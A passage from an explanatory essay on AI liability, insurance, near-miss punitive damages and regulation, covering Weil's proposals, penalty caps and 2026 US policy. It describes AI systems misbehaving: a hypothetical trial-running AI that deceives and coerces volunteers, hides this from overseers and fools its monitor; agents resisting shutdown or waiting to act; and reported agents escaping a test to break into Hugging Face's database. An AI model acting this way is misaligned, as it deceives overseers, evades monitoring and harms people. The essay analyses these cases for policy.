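No fund could compensate anyone after human extinction. Insurers, bond investors and rival developers would never have to pay for it, so they would have no financial reason to charge for the risk. If a company had a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster and a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, a private insurer would charge only for the risk of the $10 trillion disaster.

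Private schemes could still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly. Trout argues that precautions against disasters humanity would survive should also help prevent worse ones. This is plausible for protecting a model's weights from theft, since thieves might use them to cause either kind of disaster. It is less plausible for methods of shutting down a faulty coding agent, because they might not work on a more capable system that resisted being switched off.

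Charging developers a fee in advance avoids part of this problem, because it can make them more careful even if the government will never pay a claim. Trout accepts that governments could not pay after extinction either, and describes his scheme as a kind of tax on the risk. But officials would have to put a dollar value on extinction. At $1,000 trillion, a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction would add $1 trillion a year to a developer's fee. No AI company earns close to that, so the fee would in effect be a ban.

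## Damages for near misses and rules set in advance

Trout's fee would make developers pay for a catastrophe before it happened. Courts can also act before a catastrophe, by making a developer pay extra damages when a small accident shows that a much larger one was possible. Regulators can punish a developer for skipping a precaution even if no one has been hurt.

### How near-miss damages would work

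Courts usually award compensatory damages, which cover what the victims lost. They can add punitive damages, mainly to punish especially bad conduct. Weil would use punitive damages to charge developers for uninsurable risks. They would apply when a system did harm that its developer could pay for, but the system could easily have caused a catastrophe.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. It hides this from the people in charge and fools a simpler AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants seriously ill, causing each of them $100,000 of harm, and they sue.

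The developer can afford the $10 million in compensation. The court then asks what else the system might have done. Because it lies to its overseers, it might have hidden its behaviour until it could do far more damage, and the developer could not have been confident that it would fail in such a limited way. Suppose the jury hears experts from both sides and decides that releasing the system carried the 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe described earlier. Each participant then receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, to cover the $2 billion of expected harm.

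The award also has to depend on how much the precautions that protect the volunteers also reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which economists would measure with an elasticity. If measures that cut the risk to volunteers by 10% also cut the risk of a catastrophe by 5%, the elasticity is 0.5. Training the system not to deceive people would probably reduce both risks, which justifies a large award. If the system had instead injured the volunteers by misreading a dosage chart, a clearer chart would have protected them but done nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so the court would award no punitive damages.

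Without this condition, developers might spend money on the wrong precautions. Suppose the trial had a 10% chance of going wrong, and the company could prevent the injuries by paying nurses $5 million to phone every volunteer. The calls would prevent $1 million of expected harm to the volunteers but save the company $200 million in expected punitive damages. The company would pay for the calls, and its system would be as deceptive as before.

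### When the award exceeds the company's value

The $2 billion award equals the full expected harm, so it gives the developer the right incentive only if the trial was certain to go wrong. If the chance of that was 10%, the developer would pay only $200 million on average, so the award would have to be $20 billion. Damages must double for the same reason when half of all injurers escape liability.

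A start-up worth $500 million could pay the $10 million in compensation, but either punitive award would bankrupt it. The largest developers could pay both, though a larger risk would raise the awards to the limit of what they could pay. In the main example, the owners of the $1.75 trillion company bear $17.5 billion of the $100 billion yearly expected loss, so near-miss awards would have to make up the other $82.5 billion. The table shows how large each award would need to be, assuming at most one near miss or catastrophe a year.

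| Yearly chance of a near miss | Award needed | Award as a share of the company's value | Owners' expected loss per dollar of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $165 billion | 9% | $1.00 |
| 10% | $825 billion | 47% | $1.00 |
| 5% | $1.65 trillion | 94% | $1.00 |
| 2% | $4.1 trillion | 236% | $0.53 |
| 1% | $8.25 trillion | 471% | $0.35 |
| None | No case to bring | – | $0.18 |

The company can pay the full award only if near misses are at least 4.7 times as common as catastrophes. For the start-up with a 1% yearly chance of enabling a $10 billion cyberattack, near misses would have to be 19 times as common.

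Awards that the company cannot pay in full still help. If near misses happen in 2% of years, the owners bear 53 cents of each dollar of expected harm, three times as much as without the awards. The most they can lose is still the value of the company, but now they can lose it in a near miss as well as in a catastrophe.

### Catastrophes without a warning

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that his method would not work for catastrophes that are likely to come without warning. For example, an AI system might behave well until it was capable of doing enormous damage, or terrorists might succeed with an engineered disease on their first attempt. He sees no strong reason to expect warnings to be rare, but admits that other policies would have to deal with risks that are unlikely to produce them.

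The incidents of 2026 partly support him, since several AI agents broke rules without doing much damage. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, explains why two of Anthropic's incidents had no serious consequences. Its agent left some fields blank in visa applications, and the Philadelphia police flagged its murder tip as spam. But punitive damages require a lawsuit, and nobody lost enough in either incident to have much reason to bring one.

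The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a better candidate for near-miss damages. The agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's database, so there was a victim who could sue. Stronger containment would have protected Hugging Face and also made a worse escape less likely, so the elasticity would probably be high.

A warning incident also has to be small enough for the developer to pay for the harm. Kahn describes an Axios report that senior people at AI companies believe a major incident is inevitable. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly expect a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. If the attack did as much damage as NotPetya, a court could make a large developer pay for the harm and add damages for how much worse it might have been. If it were the $3.5 trillion attack on a payments system, the developer couldn't pay for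 the harm, and the case would come too late to prevent it.

### Hiding the warning signs

Near-miss damages also give developers a reason to prevent near misses without reducing the danger. Suppose the company in the main example has a near miss in 10% of years and expects an $825 billion award each time. It could add a filter that stops half of the near misses but leaves the risk of a catastrophe at 1%. If juries kept making the same award, the filter would save the company more than $41 billion a year. Juries should double the award because near misses would be half as common, but they may not know how many the filter stopped.

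The elasticity condition reduces this problem, because a company pays less for an accident if a filter of this kind would have been the cheapest way to prevent it. But the condition can also keep damages low when a system is dangerous. If phone calls were the cheapest way to protect the volunteers in the clinical trial, the court would award little extra even though the system was deceptive. Weil acknowledges that the best precautions against small harms may do less to prevent large ones, though he doubts this is likely.

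A developer could also settle before a jury heard the case. It might offer each volunteer $1 million, ten times what they lost, to keep quiet. That would cost $100 million, a twentieth of the punitive award. DuPont's industry used confidential settlements in much the same way. Near-miss damages would therefore work better alongside a rule requiring developers to report serious incidents to the government, whether or not they settled.

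### Whether a jury could set the figure

If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.02% and another at 2%, the award in the clinical trial case could be $200 million or $20 billion. Weil agrees that this is a formidable problem, but replies that regulators and charities also need to estimate the risk to decide which precautions are worth paying for. A jury would at least have seen how the system failed, so it would have more evidence than a regulator approving the system before release.

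This reply is stronger against some kinds of regulation than others. A jury must choose a figure, but a regulator may only need to know whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose better protection for model weights costs $10 million and removes a tenth of the risk. It is worth buying if the expected harm exceeds $100 million. Both experts' estimates exceed that, so both would recommend it, even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred.

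American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which most victims of AI accidents could not prove. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, but in Weil's example they are 200 times as large. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court had upheld an award more than 500 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, who would be most of a catastrophe's victims.

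Weil thinks state courts could change the rules on malice, and state legislatures or Congress could change them faster. None of them could overrule the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution, but a legislature might avoid this problem by having the government collect the money as a civil penalty. Such a penalty could also cover near misses with no victim, such as the visa applications.

### When rules work better than lawsuits

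Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation on four considerations in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Companies often know more than regulators about the risks and benefits of what they do, which favours liability because liability lets them choose their own precautions. Liability also tends to cost less to run, since courts act only after an accident, while regulators must check everybody. But regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm they might cause, or when they might not be sued for it.

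With advanced AI, these considerations conflict. Developers know far more about their models than officials do. But a catastrophe could cost more than any developer is worth, and victims might never find out whose model was involved. Shavell concluded that society often needs both liability and regulation, because neither solves all four problems. He also argued that following the rules should not automatically protect companies from lawsuits, because they would then have no reason to take useful precautions that the regulator had missed.

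Regulation avoids the ceiling because the penalty for breaking a rule does not have to match the harm. In the main example, a precaution costs $20 billion a year and is worth $8.75 billion to the owners. They will buy it if skipping it adds at least $11.25 billion in expected fines. If inspectors catch only half of violations, the fine has to be $22.5 billion, which the company could pay because it is about 1.3% of the company's value. The same fine would be enough even if the possible harm were ten times as large.

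### Should courts or regulators lead?

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulation should lead and lawsuits should fill the gaps. One reason they give is that a company can pay only so much. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider enormous awards unfair, so the legal penalty may stop growing before the company runs out of money. A case can also take years to reach a judgment.

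They also worry that liability's deterrent effect depends on each company's own estimate of the risk. Suppose five companies, each worth $1.75 trillion, could each release a system that would earn $10 billion in profit but has a 1% chance of wiping out the company's value. They estimate the risk at 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 1.8%. Their average estimate is exactly right, but the two most optimistic companies expect to lose less than $10 billion, so they release their systems. A rule requiring the same precautions from all five would not depend on their estimates. Weil's answer is compulsory insurance, which would bring in an insurer more cautious than the company's managers.

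Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that negligence law may discourage companies from investigating risks, because victims could later use the records as evidence against them. DuPont's managers put off studying PFOA for much the same reason. Legislators could require developers to investigate and document risks, or let victims claim damages without proving carelessness.

Weil would put liability at the centre and use regulation for problems that lawsuits cannot address. He contrasts AI with climate change, where a tax works better than lawsuits because economists can estimate the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. He expects lawsuits to work better for AI, because officials will struggle to work out how much risk each of a developer's decisions adds, but victims will often be able to trace the harm to a particular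 system.

Weil also argues that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, so regulators have no complete set of rules to impose. They can require established precautions, but they are poorly placed to make companies look for new ones. Under strict liability, a company that finds a better method reduces what it expects to pay in damages, even if no regulator has thought of the method. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that liability can encourage developers to go beyond the rules, but they worry that strict liability could discourage useful innovation, because developers would pay for the harm they caused without receiving all the benefits. Weil would address this with grants and prizes.

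The case for regulation is strongest for precautions that officials already understand and can check, such as protecting model weights. Weil writes that developers would probably adopt clearly worthwhile practices anyway if they expected to pay for the harm. That is true for accidents they could afford to pay for, but for larger ones it is true only if near misses are common and courts award the damages he proposes, which no court has yet done. His case for damages is strongest for safety research, because a regulator cannot easily tell a company what to discover.

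Van der Merwe and colleagues want legislators to strengthen liability, and Weil wants Congress or the states to act early so that companies know what they face. Both want legislators to act, so they disagree less about who should lead than it may seem. Neither liability nor regulation reaches every developer. Weil notes that strict national liability could push development abroad, where the country's courts could not easily reach it. Regulators would have similar trouble fining a foreign company, although they could block its products.

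### The limits on fines

Legislators have set their own caps on penalties, most of them far below what the largest developers could pay. California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature originally passed. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models. Its highest fines, 7% of revenue or €35 million, apply to banned uses of AI such as social scoring.

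The next table applies these limits to a company worth $1.75 trillion with yearly revenue of $50 billion, roughly what Anthropic will take in during 2026 if its fourth quarter matches its third. The last column shows how many maximum fines it would take to make the owners buy the $20 billion precaution.

| Law | Largest fine | Share of the company's value | Maximum fines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
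| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.00006% | 11,250 |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.0002% | 3,750 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $1.5 billion | 0.09% | 7.5 |

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. The largest fine for one violation is $1 million, which may be enough to make a company file a report that costs $50,000 to write. The American laws were not meant to make a company spend $20 billion on a precaution. SB 53 counts damage of more than $1 billion from a single incident as catastrophic, so its largest fine for one violation is less than a thousandth of that damage.

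Breaking a rule can also cost a company more than the fine. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat a violation of a safety law as strong evidence of negligence, so a company that ignored its own published safety plan might lose a later lawsuit it would otherwise have won. European officials can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, which could cost a developer with many European customers far more than a fine. Cruise lost its business in a similar way after California suspended its permits.

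### What American officials have chosen

The Trump administration has so far relied mainly on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He also refused to give developers a "liability shield" and held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*).

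If the government refuses to limit AI developers' liability, the most a company can lose remains its full value, whereas a law like the Price-Anderson Act would lower that maximum. Refusing may also make developers less confident of a bailout, though governments have bailed out companies after insisting that they would not. The maximum penalty still wouldn't cover harm beyond a company's value, and the penalty wouldn't come any sooner.

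Penalties under existing law may not even reach the ceiling. Stanciuc explains that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and that possibly no one would be liable.

Two proposals in Congress would close some of these gaps. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This resembles a negligence rule, which in the main example doubled what the owners would pay for a precaution the court expected. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, so it could also discourage them from releasing a system that no reasonable precaution would make safe.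 Under either bill, the owners could still lose no more than the company.

The administration has also asked developers to accept checks before anything goes wrong. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and on 3 December they agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date.

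If an outside auditor found that a developer was careless and customers learned of it, the developer could lose reputation and business before it caused any harm. But the accord sets no deadline for the audits, according to Stan, and a company that breaks a voluntary pledge owes no fine. The developers also choose and pay the auditors, who may hesitate to offend a client.

### Amodei's outline of a law

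In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and limits on how fast the most capable models advance. As Parekh describes the proposal, developers would have to assess even models they used only internally, since those can be stolen too. Evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, like the examiners who work inside large banks. A government agency could stop a company from training or releasing a model if its safeguards had not kept up with its abilities.

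The speed limit would require a company to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted on its own.

The power to stop a training run could change a developer's incentives much more than the existing fines do. Suppose the $1.75 trillion company skips the $20 billion precaution, and the agency blocks its next model until it complies. If rivals permanently take customers worth 1% of the company in the meantime, the owners lose $17.5 billion. That is more than the $11.25 billion needed to make the precaution worth buying, so the threat would work if the agency had at least about a two-in-three chance of noticing the missing precaution. The owners would face the loss within months, and it would not depend on a near miss or a court's estimate of the harm.

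Giving an agency the power to block unsafe models would also work for risks of extinction. But the agency would need staff who could judge the most advanced models, and it might block a safe one by mistake or give in to a powerful company. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined procedure so that they aren't arbitrary or secret.

Amodei would keep liability alongside the new rules but, unlike Bessent, rejects the idea that liability alone can ensure safety. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits, which was also Shavell's view in 1984. But he would hold companies liable only when they failed to take reasonable care, while Weil and Trahan would hold careful companies liable too.

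OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on the same day, calling for shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass people. Parekh notes that they named no government role and no means of enforcement. A company that broke such limits would mainly risk its reputation.

Amodei's outline is not yet a bill. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and are preparing AI legislation, according to Parekh. But any federal law would normally need President Trump's signature, and he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.
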